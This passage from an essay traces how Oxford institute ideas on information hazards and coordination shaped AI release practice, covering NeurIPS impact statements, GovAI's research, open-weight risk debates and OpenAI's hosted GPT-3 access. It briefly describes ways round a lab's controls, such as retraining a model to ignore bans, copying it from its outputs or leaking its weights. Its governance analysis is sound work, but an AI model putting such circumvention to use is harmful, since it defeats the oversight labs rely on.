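| Ovadya and Whittlestone | Bostrom cited and adapted | Absent, but a related "defector problem" | Delay to build defences, unnamed |
| Whittlestone and Ovadya | Absent | Part of the reasoning, unnamed | Delay to build defences, unnamed |
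| Partnership on AI, project page | Described, unnamed | Described loosely, unnamed | Part of the reasoning, unnamed |
| Montreal AI Ethics Institute | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Partnership on AI, white paper | Bostrom cited once | Absent | Absent |

One sentence on the project page refers to both efforts to decide when to publish "potentially hazardous information" and the danger of poor coordination. It sounds like a summary of Bostrom's papers on information hazards and the unilateralist's curse. The page also lists questions for researchers, including whether their work contributes to defence against malicious use.

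In a footnote to the white paper, the Partnership quotes Bostrom's definition while discussing a risk of its own advice. Researchers who describe how their work could be misused may show criminals how to misuse it, so the description could itself be an "infohazard". The Partnership suggests showing such passages to reviewers and removing them before publication. It uses the concept correctly, but none of its six recommendations depends on it. Another footnote better explains their origin. There the Partnership says its thinking was "heavily influenced by how other high-stakes fields approach responsible research", and the fields it had studied included biosecurity and cybersecurity.

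### Links to FHI

Peter Eckersley, the Partnership's director of research, had the closest connection to the institute. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013), he and FHI's Anders Sandberg tentatively favoured openly developing software copies of human brains, provided the computers running them could be kept secure. Eckersley also co-wrote the Malicious Use report, so by the time he helped describe the dinner, he had already considered whether AI researchers should delay publishing some findings. But he was also a computer security expert who had worked at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and that background can explain the emphasis on responsible disclosure equally well.

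Eckersley does not appear in the white paper's acknowledgements. Rosie Campbell, who led the project and the writing, had come from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, whose founder, Stuart Russell, shared many of FHI's concerns about advanced AI. She and Steven Adler, who co-wrote the account of the dinner, later worked at OpenAI.

The Partnership thanks nine outsiders for significant contributions, and none of them gave an affiliation with FHI or GovAI. They included Ovadya, two researchers at Lancaster University, an editor of *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and staff of Google and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Another 20 people gave feedback, and at least five of them had some connection to FHI. Markus Anderljung was at GovAI, then still part of FHI, and Miles Brundage had worked at FHI before OpenAI. Toby Shevlane, Carolyn Ashurst and Carina Prunkl had written a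 guide with Anderljung for GovAI. These five could have suggested FHI's ideas, but only the footnote on infohazards shows any clear sign of them.

### Effects on releases

OpenAI's final report on GPT-2 mentions Salesforce's language model CTRL and the Deepfake Detection Challenge as two trials by members of the Partnership. Salesforce's researchers wrote that experts at the Partnership had reviewed CTRL before its release. They published the full model with questions from the Partnership's early drafts and a code of conduct that had no legal force. The consultation affected how Salesforce presented CTRL but did not lead the company to hold the model back.

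Facebook, Microsoft, the Partnership and several universities organized the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition to build software that recognizes faked videos. The best entry classified only about 65% of previously unseen videos correctly. Funding detectors fits the idea of differential technological development, but Facebook also needed them to police its own platform.

In October 2023 the Partnership issued guidance on deploying foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The white paper had listed common rules for deployment as future work. Under the guidance, a company selects its model's level of capability and planned type of release, and receives a matching list of practices. For the most advanced models, the Partnership recommends starting with staged release and restricted access, and considering open weights only after the company is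 confident it can manage the risks.

OpenAI used staged release and restricted access in 2019, before the Partnership had recommended anything. Both were common at leading labs by 2026, but that is weak evidence that the project changed what labs do. Ethics review at conferences, the practice closest to the white paper's advice, also began before the white paper came out.

### The NeurIPS impact statements

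NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, told authors in 2020 to include a statement of their work's possible effects on society, good and bad. Reviewers could also flag papers that raised ethical problems. VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* quotes a spokesman saying that flagged papers would need a positive assessment from reviewers with expertise in ethics as well as machine learning.

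The proposal for impact statements came from outside FHI, from Brent Hecht and other members of the Association for Computing Machinery's Future of Computing Academy in March 2018. They were worried about privacy, democracy and jobs, and had begun discussing the harms of computing at a meeting in June 2017, months before the Malicious Use report came out. One of the 2020 organizers, whom Shevlane calls "Taylor", told him that a colleague had shared Hecht's paper with the programme chairs and that it "made a lot of sense to us".

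A more immediate cause of ethics review was criticism on Twitter of some papers at the 2019 conference, including one on generating a picture of a speaker's face from a recording of their voice. The Partnership brought some of those involved together at the AI Broader Impacts Workshop during the 2020 conference. Its agenda lists Hecht and a NeurIPS ethics adviser on a panel that Campbell chaired. In the white paper, the Partnership says its peer review recommendation is based on Hecht's proposal.

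In 2020 the conference accepted nearly 2,000 papers and sent 13 submissions to ethics review. More may have been flagged, but only those with strong technical reviews went to the ethics reviewers that year. According to the organizers' account, reproduced on the blog Computational Complexity (2021), they rejected four of the 13 for ethical reasons and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes. The other two presumably needed no changes on ethical grounds.

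In 2021 the NeurIPS organizers recruited 105 ethics reviewers and stopped limiting ethics review to papers that were likely to be accepted. The conference still rejected only one paper on ethical grounds that year. In 2023, 396 people volunteered as ethics reviewers, according to Chen, Mackey and Poland's *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process*.

Shevlane argues that the system mainly educates researchers and does little to stop dangerous technology from spreading. In 2021, for example, the conference considered a paper on identifying people by how they play chess, a method that might work for other behaviour, such as writing. The organizers asked for more discussion of the ethical problems. The authors added a section arguing that chess was a harmless setting for studying the risks, and the conference accepted the paper. Some authors also resented the impact statements, and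 one compared writing them to writing fiction in a survey response.

GovAI became involved after NeurIPS announced the requirement. In 2020, Ashurst, Anderljung, Shevlane and four others wrote a guide to help authors with their statements, and the Montreal institute and the Partnership both referred readers to it. Several of them also co-wrote an article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* calling on conferences to give authors clearer guidance and examples, advice the Partnership repeated in the white paper. Ashurst and other colleagues later found that the average statement in 2020 was about seven sentences long, and that around 10% of papers simply said the requirement did not apply. GovAI may have improved some of the statements, but NeurIPS would have required them without it.

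## GovAI's research agenda and the question of whether publishing helps attackers

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), whose researchers wrote the guide for NeurIPS authors, was the part of FHI that worked most directly on what companies and governments should do about AI. Its founder, the political scientist Allan Dafoe, started a research group on the global politics of AI at Yale in 2016 and another at FHI in 2017. GovAI succeeded both groups in 2018 and grew into FHI's largest team.

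GovAI left Oxford in 2021. Sandberg writes that it wanted to escape the Faculty of Philosophy's bureaucracy. GovAI's own announcement, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, says that DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior job. Oxford told GovAI that he could not hold both posts, and that it could not remain a university centre unless he held both. The two accounts are compatible, because the announcement also mentions that a non-profit would have less administration, but the job offer prompted the move.

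GovAI planned to keep Dafoe as co-leader while he worked at DeepMind. One reader objected that DeepMind belonged to Google's parent company, while GovAI's agenda included regulating AI companies. GovAI replied that people would recuse themselves when they had a clear conflict of interest, and that no single sector (industry, government or academia) would have a majority on its board. In the end, Dafoe became president, an advisory role, and Ben Garfinkel took over as acting director.

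### The 2018 agenda

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) lists research questions for people entering the field. He asks what a leading lab and governments would need to know if the lab expected to develop AI with superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking or persuasion within 6 to 24 months. He divides the work into the technical possibilities, the politics of the people and states competing over AI, and the institutions they would ideally build.

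The agenda uses none of the terms "information hazard", "unilateralist's curse" and "differential technological development", although parts of it resemble each idea.

Dafoe comes closest to discussing information hazards when he considers whether labs should stop publishing. Citing Bostrom's paper on openness, he writes that if a race is likely, and close races are more dangerous, it would arguably be better for the leaders to keep their capabilities from spreading. He worries mainly about a rival catching up, whereas OpenAI worried that a stranger might misuse GPT-2.

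Dafoe comes close to differential technological development when he asks which AI capabilities will favour defence, and whether AI that gives wise advice will arrive before AI that could win a war with one cyberattack. Bostrom recommended changing the order in which technologies arrive, whereas Dafoe mostly asks researchers to predict it, though he also asks how to make stabilizing capabilities more likely.

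The unilateralist's curse is harder to find. Dafoe includes overconfidence and differing theories of what safety requires in a list of things that could defeat efforts at safety. If labs disagree about the danger, the most confident one will probably deploy first, which is how the curse works. But Dafoe doesn't draw that conclusion. He explains racing through incentives, since a lab or country may fully understand the risk and accept it to get ahead of a rival.

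Most of the agenda's tools come from international relations and economics. Dafoe treats the dangers of AI as negative externalities, or harms to people other than those who cause them. He takes arms races, first-mover advantages and the offence–defence balance from the study of war. He considers four models of international control, ranging in strength from an agency that sets safety standards to a body that controls the technology itself, as some American officials proposed for atomic energy in 1946. He also wants to estimate a "safety production function", which would show how much safety a developer gets for a given amount of money, time or talent. Ordinary institutions may cope if safety adds 1–10% to the cost of a system, but governments may need much more drastic ones if it more than doubles the cost.

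FHI's influence is clearest in the agenda's premises. Dafoe recommends *Superintelligence* as an overview of the field and repeatedly cites *Racing to the Precipice*. He also thanks Bostrom among the people who especially helped him. The same group includes Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, so people at the labs helped shape the agenda before it could influence them.

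GovAI's later work is much closer to companies' daily decisions. GovAI (2026) reports that its research team grew from 11 to 17 people in 2025. The team studied how outsiders could check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, and how people who discover flaws in AI systems should report them, a question from computer security. It also ran a randomized trial in which AI tools raised productivity by 34–140% on most of the legal tasks, and compared the cost of data centres in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. The six research areas GovAI describes do not include great-power war or totalitarianism, which were prominent in 2018. In 2026, however, GovAI published work on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, a possibility already in Dafoe's agenda.

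GovAI's descriptions of these research areas don't use FHI's three terms either, though they do mention "dual-use" capabilities, a term from biosecurity. GovAI says that AI companies writing safety and security policies increasingly asked its researchers for advice in 2025. These requests are better evidence of influence than shared vocabulary, but GovAI doesn't name the companies or say whether they took the advice.

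### How a publication can help attackers and defenders

In February 2020, three months after OpenAI released the full GPT-2, GovAI researchers Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) published *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, a framework for deciding whether a scientific paper does more to help people misuse a technology or to help others prevent that misuse. They thought both sides of the GPT-2 debate had borrowed too freely from computer security. For example, Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticized OpenAI, saying such models were not dangerous. When his own team released CTRL, he said they were dangerous and that this was a reason to publish, as in information security.

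The framework covers only deliberate misuse, not accidents or the general benefits of open science. A lab could therefore conclude that a paper helps attackers on balance and still have good reason to publish it.

A publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not otherwise have had it. Some attackers could make the discovery themselves or learn it from other attackers. Others might never read the paper, or might lack the money and skill to apply it. Publication makes the most difference to those in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Which attackers fall in this zone depends on what a lab releases. A new scientific insight mainly helps capable groups that had not quite reached it, code helps less capable ones, and weights help anyone who can't afford to train the model.

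Labs often argue that publishing does no harm because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument. If ten labs all reason this way, each may be right about the other nine, and together they release something that none of them would have released alone. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Like the principle of conformity, this addresses a collective problem, but Bostrom and his co-authors want a lab to trust its own estimate less, while Shevlane and Dafoe want it to decide as if it were setting policy for every lab.

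Defenders also benefit from publication only if they didn't already have the knowledge and can use it. How much they benefit depends on how many people will look for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. All three factors favor defenders when the knowledge is about a software flaw, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a reasonable chance of finding a software flaw themselves, so keeping it secret does less to stop them.

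Many other fields lack such an easy fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete solution was to stop using master keys, which would have required owners all over the world to change locks by hand. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. In nuclear engineering, publishing favours attackers even more, because a centrifuge design helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour build a shelter.

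Shevlane and Dafoe think AI is often more like locks than software, because it can exploit ordinary social habits. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People recognize each other by voice, and a software patch can't change that habit. Automatic detectors might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade them, and a phone company would have to monitor calls and deal with false alarms. Defenders may also gain little from a publication. Facebook, for instance, employed many AI researchers who could probably have made the same discoveries, while most fraudsters could not.

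The paper tentatively concludes that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing computer security research does. It offers examples but no measurements, so the fraction could be small. The conclusion also applies less well when an AI model finds software flaws, because defenders can patch them.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab has built a system that can imitate anyone's voice, and 1,000 criminal groups would like to use it to trick companies into sending money. Ten groups could build such a system on their own. Another 40 could build it after reading the lab's paper, and 450 more could use it only if they could download the finished model. The remaining 500 couldn't use it even then. Each group that has the system attempts 20 frauds a year. These numbers are invented to illustrate the framework.

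| What the lab releases | Groups with the system | Attempts a year | Share of attempts that new defences must stop to prevent an increase in fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 200 | None |
| The paper | 50 | 1,000 | 80% |
| The paper and the weights | 500 | 10,000 | 98% |

The best defence may be a rule that employees call back on a known number before they send money. Suppose publicity around the release persuades enough companies to adopt this rule to stop 60% of attempts. Successful frauds would still double if the lab published the paper, and would increase twentyfold if it released the weights. A software patch that automatically reached 99% of computers would outweigh the increase in attempts in either case, which is why the software analogy is so tempting. The lab could also warn companies without publishing the paper or the weights. If the warning alone led them to adopt the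 rule, fraud would fall by 60%, as long as the warning didn't also inspire more groups to build the system.

All three disclosures carry an information hazard by Bostrom's definition, but Shevlane and Dafoe's framework helps the lab choose between them. Bostrom had already said that the benefits of information matter and that its format can be changed, and Lewis and colleagues had shown that the danger depends on the attackers' skill. Shevlane and Dafoe mainly add a careful account of the defenders, including the effort needed to get them to act.

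In "The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge", Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe cite Bostrom's *Information Hazards* only in an appendix, for the point that many harms from technology are unintended. They take the offence–defence balance from international relations and don't cite the paper on the unilateralist's curse. They suggest that researchers prepare defensive tools and publish those "differentially", which applies the idea of differential technological development to papers. But since two FHI researchers made so little use of Bostrom's typology when writing about dangerous publications, the typology probably did little to determine what OpenAI released.

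### Open weights and marginal risk

By 2023, companies such as Meta were releasing the weights of large language models, and GovAI applied similar reasoning to these releases. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that some future models would probably be too dangerous to release in this irreversible way, at least at first. They accepted that open release had helped researchers and limited the power of large companies, but thought labs could achieve some of these benefits in other ways, such as by giving outside researchers special access.

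Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues answered this kind of argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They said critics should measure the *marginal risk* of open models, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could do without it. To do this, they said, an analyst should name a specific threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show how much risk an open model adds and how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and state any assumptions. For example, a model that explains how to make a pathogen adds little risk if the same instructions are easy to find online. They found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps, so the evidence was too weak to show how much risk open models added.

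The two papers conflict less than their reputations suggest. Seger and colleagues were mainly concerned with future models, while Kapoor's team was assessing the evidence on existing ones, so both could be right. The two groups differ more over whether the burden of proof should fall on those who want to release a model or those who want to stop its release.

Marginal risk also has a problem that Shevlane and Dafoe had tried to avoid. Once one lab has released a model, the next can count it as part of the existing risk. Suppose ten labs in turn each release a model 5% more dangerous than the last. Each release looks harmless by comparison, but the tenth model is 63% more dangerous than the one they started from. GovAI raised a related concern in 2025 about company policies that allow weaker safeguards when a competitor has released a similar model. The least cautious lab can then lower the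 standard for the others, much as the most optimistic one does in the unilateralist's curse.

The best evidence of marginal risk affecting a release comes from OpenAI. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it trained the larger model to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks, as an attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reported that the resulting model still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and added at most slightly to what other open models could do in biology. OpenAI said at the release that these results contributed to its decision. That statement may be a polished justification, but the tests came first and could have shown a greater risk. No similar record connects any of FHI's three ideas to a release.

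It is harder to tell how much AI helps someone who wants to make a pathogen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to those needed to build a virus. About 5% of those with access to language models completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks, so the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit. It also tested models from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are considerably stronger.

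Forecasts are more worrying. A study that GovAI helped develop asked experts how AI would affect the risk of epidemics, and found that models had already passed thresholds the experts had not expected until after 2030. In another GovAI report, Luca Righetti estimated the effect of AI enabling an extra 10% of people with a science degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helping them plan an attack. The annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1%, he estimated, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The experts and forecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median estimates but were very uncertain.

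These estimates apply to AI in general. Using them to argue against an open release requires showing that attackers couldn't get the same help from a hosted model, whose owner can refuse requests and ban users. Filtering training data may also make open models safer. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing dangerous biology from a model's training data made the knowledge much harder to train back in, although the model could still use such information if someone supplied it in a prompt. The developers of Evo 2 took a similar approach with viruses.

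### Staff moves to the labs

People who change jobs can take with them ideas that aren't in any paper. At least six people moved from FHI or GovAI to a leading AI company, directly or after another job.

| Person | Role at FHI or GovAI | Later role at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Researcher at FHI | DeepMind by 2017; OpenAI from 2021, leading alignment research; Anthropic from May 2024 |
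| Miles Brundage | Researcher at FHI | OpenAI, 2018–2024, in policy research and later as an adviser on preparing for AGI |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Researcher on AI governance | OpenAI from about 2020, in policy and legal roles |
| Jade Leung | Co-founder of GovAI | OpenAI by 2023, working on governance |
| Allan Dafoe | Founder and director of GovAI | DeepMind from 2021, leading work on strategy and governance |
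| Toby Shevlane | Researcher at GovAI | DeepMind from April 2022 |

As of November 2026, GovAI's *Team* page gives Dafoe's title as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance at Google DeepMind. It also lists several other people at DeepMind as affiliates, but that doesn't show they moved there from GovAI. The connection to Anthropic is weaker, since Leike spent years at DeepMind and OpenAI before joining. Leung and others also went into government.

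Most of these people worked on policy or safety, where they could advise on a release but probably couldn't stop one. OpenAI's board had more power. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley sat on it until November 2023, when they and two other directors dismissed Sam Altman. He returned within days. Toner and McCauley had been advising GovAI since 2021 and are now on its board. The directors said they had lost confidence in Altman's candour, and they did not present the dismissal as a dispute about releasing a model.

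### Shared funding

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for much of the early work on risks from AI, funded both FHI and OpenAI. Sandberg reports that it gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, although much of the second grant went unspent because the faculty limited hiring. In 2017, Open Philanthropy also promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. By July 2022, the foundation had given GovAI nearly $3 million, according to *Centre for the Governance of AI*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum.

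The foundation's staff took part in the research too. Dafoe thanked Karnofsky and his colleague Luke Muehlhauser in his 2018 agenda. Muehlhauser also commented on the offence–defence paper, which Open Philanthropy helped fund. He later joined Anthropic's board and served until 2024.

FHI's ideas could have reached the labs through these connections, but shared funding and hiring could also explain the similar views without FHI's ideas having had any influence. A foundation worried about advanced AI will look for people with the same worry to support. If it finds some at an Oxford institute and others at a lab in San Francisco, the two groups will have similar views even if they never talk. Hiring has the same effect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 young researchers already fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and FHI and a lab's policy team each hire 20 of those 100. All 40 will share the fear,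 although neither organization has persuaded anyone. If some of them later change jobs, the moves will look like a channel of influence.

The dates suggest that Open Philanthropy's money did not cause OpenAI's turn from openness. Altman was planning limits on release in 2015, two years before the grant. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than 30 times the grant, and OpenAI became more closed as its dependence on Open Philanthropy declined. The grant may still have mattered through Karnofsky's seat on the board, but no public record shows him using that position to change a release.

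A shared funder or pool of recruits can explain why people at FHI and the labs worried about the same dangers, but it explains less well why they would choose the same unusual response, such as OpenAI's public experiment with GPT-2.

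## Access through an interface, from GPT-3 to outside evaluators

OpenAI eventually published all of GPT-2's weights but kept those of its successor, GPT-3, private. From June 2020 it let customers use GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sent text over the internet to OpenAI's servers, where GPT-3 ran, and received the model's continuation.

A lab that hosts a model can set conditions, watch how people use it, cut off anyone who breaks the rules, and change or withdraw the model later. It has much less control over a downloaded copy, which the user can run in private, alter and keep for good. Shevlane describes how OpenAI used the powers that come with hosting. Developers needed its approval before launching a product built on GPT-3, and its rules excluded deceptive, political and adult applications. Staff sometimes got a login to a customer's product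 and tried to misuse it. OpenAI relied on software to flag suspicious text because, in March 2021, GPT-3 was generating about 4.5 billion words a day. Reading all of that would have taken more than 37,000 people, each working eight hours at 250 words a minute.

In April 2021 this monitoring showed that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI asked the game's makers to add a filter, which also blocked innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". If the makers had downloaded the weights, OpenAI would probably never have known about the stories. But the monitoring did not catch Liam Porr, a Berkeley student who borrowed a PhD student's access in the summer of 2020 and posted self-help articles by GPT-3 as if a person had written them. One reached the top of the Hacker News forum. Porr stopped by choice after two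 weeks. The articles themselves were harmless, and OpenAI couldn't tell from the text that he was deceiving readers.

### A research tool that became a product

Shevlane calls the interface both an attempt to make money and a chance to experiment with governance, but his sources at OpenAI say it began as an internal tool. According to Cameron, the senior employee who also told him about GPT-2, researchers proposed it in about January 2020 because they learned more about large models when more colleagues could try them. People soon realized that it might be good enough to sell. Cameron says that showing OpenAI could earn money helped its relationship with Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion the year before. For Robin, from the policy team, the interface also resolved what had been left unfinished with GPT-2, which some research partners had already used through a secure interface. OpenAI's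 policy staff therefore didn't need an outside theory to see the advantages.

When OpenAI launched the API, it publicly gave three main reasons for choosing one over open source. The first was that selling the technology would help pay for its work. OpenAI also argued that an API was "inherently safer", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, because nobody could predict every use and OpenAI could adjust access if one proved harmful. It quoted both reasons again in a later submission to the NTIA, a US government agency. OpenAI thus made the safety argument from the launch onward, although one would expect a company to explain its decisions flatteringly in a launch announcement.

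In September 2020, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products (OpenAI, 2020). Commercial interest and concern about misuse can both explain why OpenAI didn't release the weights to everyone, but only commercial interest explains this licence well.

Shevlane concludes that the interface was "a product of the lab's commercial incentives", and that OpenAI took its means of control from commercial software. In a footnote, he guesses that OpenAI would have kept GPT-3's weights private for a long time even if it had never pursued a product. If he is right, worry about misuse might have been enough to keep the weights private, and outsiders got to use GPT-3 because OpenAI needed money. A company that cared only about money would probably have sold access too, though perhaps with fewer rules.

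The GPT-3 researchers also took some precautions, which look more like FHI's ideas than the interface does. Cameron says that the team held back the paper for some months because of worries about artificial general intelligence, then deliberately made it long and dull. OpenAI published it in May 2020 without a blog post. In Bostrom's terms, the team was trying to reduce an attention hazard. But Cameron doesn't use the term, and the team had a closer precedent in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2018 decision to publish less so as not to speed up AI. OpenAI's own product then drew the attention the team had tried to avoid. Early users shared examples of GPT-3 writing working software, and Google searches for the model peaked in the third week of July.

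The interface also did not stop the paper's main lesson from spreading, that making a language model much larger gives it new abilities. Connor Leahy, the former undergraduate who had withheld his copy of GPT-2, told Shevlane that nearly all the damage was done when the paper came out. Several companies, including DeepMind, Huawei and Microsoft, built similar models within about two years. OpenAI had kept control of what Bostrom would call a data hazard, the model itself, but had released the idea hazard, partly for convenience. Robin said that staff discussed the likely effects of such papers but found the arguments on each side too abstract to settle, whereas they could enforce definite rules for using a product.

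### The theory of structured access

*Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave the practice its name 19 months after the launch. It proposed that developers offer "controlled, arm's length interactions" with their AI systems instead of distributing them. The aim is to let people use safe capabilities while keeping dangerous ones from becoming widely available. This requires *use controls*, which limit what people may do with the system, and *modification controls*, which stop them from altering or reverse-engineering it to get around those limits, for example by retraining a model to ignore a ban on writing propaganda.

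The central argument is that a trained model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A lab that publishes the weights releases the model as information, which is hard to take back and hard to divide into safe and dangerous parts.

It is sometimes possible to share a necessary fact while keeping related facts private, which is called *structured transparency*. The standard example is a sniffer dog, which can show police whether a bag contains drugs without revealing what else is in it. A language model's abilities are harder to divide this way, because the ones that help a novelist also help a propagandist. Microsoft ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive text. The company released most of the model but withheld the code that produces its replies. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute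 online could run the whole chatbot.

People use a hosted model remotely, so the lab can approve one application, refuse another, and reverse either decision later. This matters because by the time people know what a technology does to society, it has usually spread too far to control, a problem social scientists call the Collingridge dilemma. OpenAI could not undo any step of GPT-2's staged release, but with GPT-3 it could offer the largest model immediately and tighten the rules later.

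*Structured access* has clear links to FHI. It thanks Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Eric Drexler, who all worked at the institute, and it cites Bostrom in connection with structured transparency. These links show how the theory came about, but the GPT-3 product, which the paper presents as an early example, already existed.

Shevlane could have influenced OpenAI before he published anything. He began his research in 2019, worked at GovAI while doing it, and was interviewing OpenAI's staff by 2020. But his published interviews contain no sign that he or anyone else at FHI suggested the interface. Cameron traces it to colleagues who wanted a better research tool, and Shevlane got access to GPT-3 after asking someone at OpenAI for an interview about it. His 2020 paper with Dafoe on whether publishing helps attackers came out in February, about a month after work on the interface had begun. On this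 evidence, the theory described what OpenAI was already doing.

Cohere in Canada and AI21 Labs in Israel copied the practice. They built models like GPT-3, sold access to them and adopted rules very similar to OpenAI's. Shevlane noticed that in AI21's terms of use, the company's own name often linked to OpenAI's Charter by mistake, evidently because whoever drafted the terms had worked from OpenAI's documents.

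### Six levels of release

By 2023 labs were releasing models in so many ways that "open" and "closed" no longer described them well. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranged these release methods on a six-level scale. Solaiman had been first author on OpenAI's final GPT-2 report before moving to Hugging Face, which by then ran a large website for sharing models.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
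|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Successive releases over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Simple use through a website or app | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
| Cloud or API | Access for their own programs, sometimes with further training | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The weights, code, training data and documentation | BLOOM |

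Openness makes a model easier to study and harder to control, and it spreads power that would otherwise stay with a few large companies. In Solaiman's account, API access makes structured access possible, because a lab can permit research and still keep track of it. A lab also has to decide whether to screen applicants, which it can do at several levels of access. Screening works poorly for downloads, because an approved researcher can pass the file to someone the lab hasn't screened.

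Staged release, the second level, fits the scale awkwardly because it is a schedule, and a lab that follows one may end up at any level. Solaiman acknowledges that GPT-2, for example, has been downloadable since 2019.

Solaiman also placed prominent models from 2018 to 2022 on the scale, and found that labs restricted language models more often after GPT-2's staged release. The most powerful models from large companies tended to be closed, while those with fewer than six billion parameters were generally more open. OpenAI's example may have contributed, but models were also becoming more valuable and more capable, so labs had commercial and safety reasons to restrict them regardless.

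### Power, copying and research

Critics of OpenAI's interface said it concentrated power in the company. Shevlane accepts that it did, but replies that publishing weights doesn't give the public a vote on how people use AI either. He thinks an interface makes democratic control easier because a government can regulate the company that runs it. His example is the draft EU AI Act, which placed duties on the "provider" that puts a system into service. If a university publishes a model and a company adapts it, the university may not count as a provider, and the company can't change how the university collected the training data. A lab that hosts its own model is responsible for both developing the model and putting it into service, and can see all its uses.

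Governments could therefore regulate hosted models more easily, but until they do, the lab alone makes the rules. Cameron said that small companies shouldn't be making such decisions but had to in the absence of regulation. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggests that labs could hand the decisions to a neutral third party, which OpenAI had not done for GPT-3.

Interface controls also fail if people can get an equivalent model elsewhere. This could happen in three ways.

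- **Another lab builds one.** The computing for GPT-3 cost an estimated $5 million, against at most $50,000 for GPT-2. EleutherAI, a research collective that Leahy helped to lead, set out to build an open version but couldn't get enough chips. In February 2022, it released a model about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Cameron had expected OpenAI's lead to last "a year, at best". It lasted about two, until Meta offered the equally large OPT-175B for download.
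- **A customer trains a copy on the model's answers.** OpenAI made this harder by limiting how much each customer could use GPT-3, and by showing only the five likeliest options for each next word. Robin thought that only one of the biggest customers could manage it.
- **Someone leaks the weights.** In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before a planned release of the weights. According to Solaiman, they leaked 12 days later.

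The first of these is close to the unilateralist's curse, because one lab that publishes a similar model can undo the restrictions of all the others. High costs reduce the problem by reducing the number of labs. If each lab has a 0.16 chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does so is about 0.8 with ten labs but only about 0.3 with two. Robin, whose employer was one of the few organizations with much more computing power than the rest, said that having so few made it easier to coordinate. This is an argument for the concentration of power that critics dislike.

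The third objection is that outsiders can't study a hosted model properly. In one respect the interface was a clear improvement on GPT-2, because universities could study the model without OpenAI having to trust them with the weights. Within about four months, more than 15 had joined OpenAI's academic programme, compared with the four partners it had named in 2019. Researchers tested GPT-3's mathematics and truthfulness, and found that it reproduced prejudice against Muslims. Users got it to write much better code than OpenAI's own staff had got from it.

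But they could study only the model's inputs and outputs. They couldn't examine its internal workings, compare versions from different stages of training or search the training data. One language researcher pointed out that without the data, nobody could tell whether GPT-3 had solved a new problem or had seen the answer online. Usage limits also forced academics to ration their experiments. Paying for more usage didn't fully solve this, because the limits were partly meant to prevent copying. One university group with free access briefly became OpenAI's third-largest user, and the company had to bring up the cost.

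Shevlane thinks labs could fix much of this by giving researchers special logins with deeper access than customers have. Researchers could also send code to the lab, which would run it on the model and return only the results. When apc shared the proposal on the Alignment Forum, a reader objected that good research tools are hard to build and labs may be reluctant to share them. The objection seems fair, because a lab pays for such access while the benefits go mostly to others. A lab that is too restrictive may also encourage people to copy its model. Leahy wanted an open version of GPT-3 so that researchers with little money could study how it worked, and the Grover team had built its own model for a similar reason.

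### Evaluators inside the labs

In late 2026 two leading labs gave selected outsiders a kind of access that is not on Solaiman's scale. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

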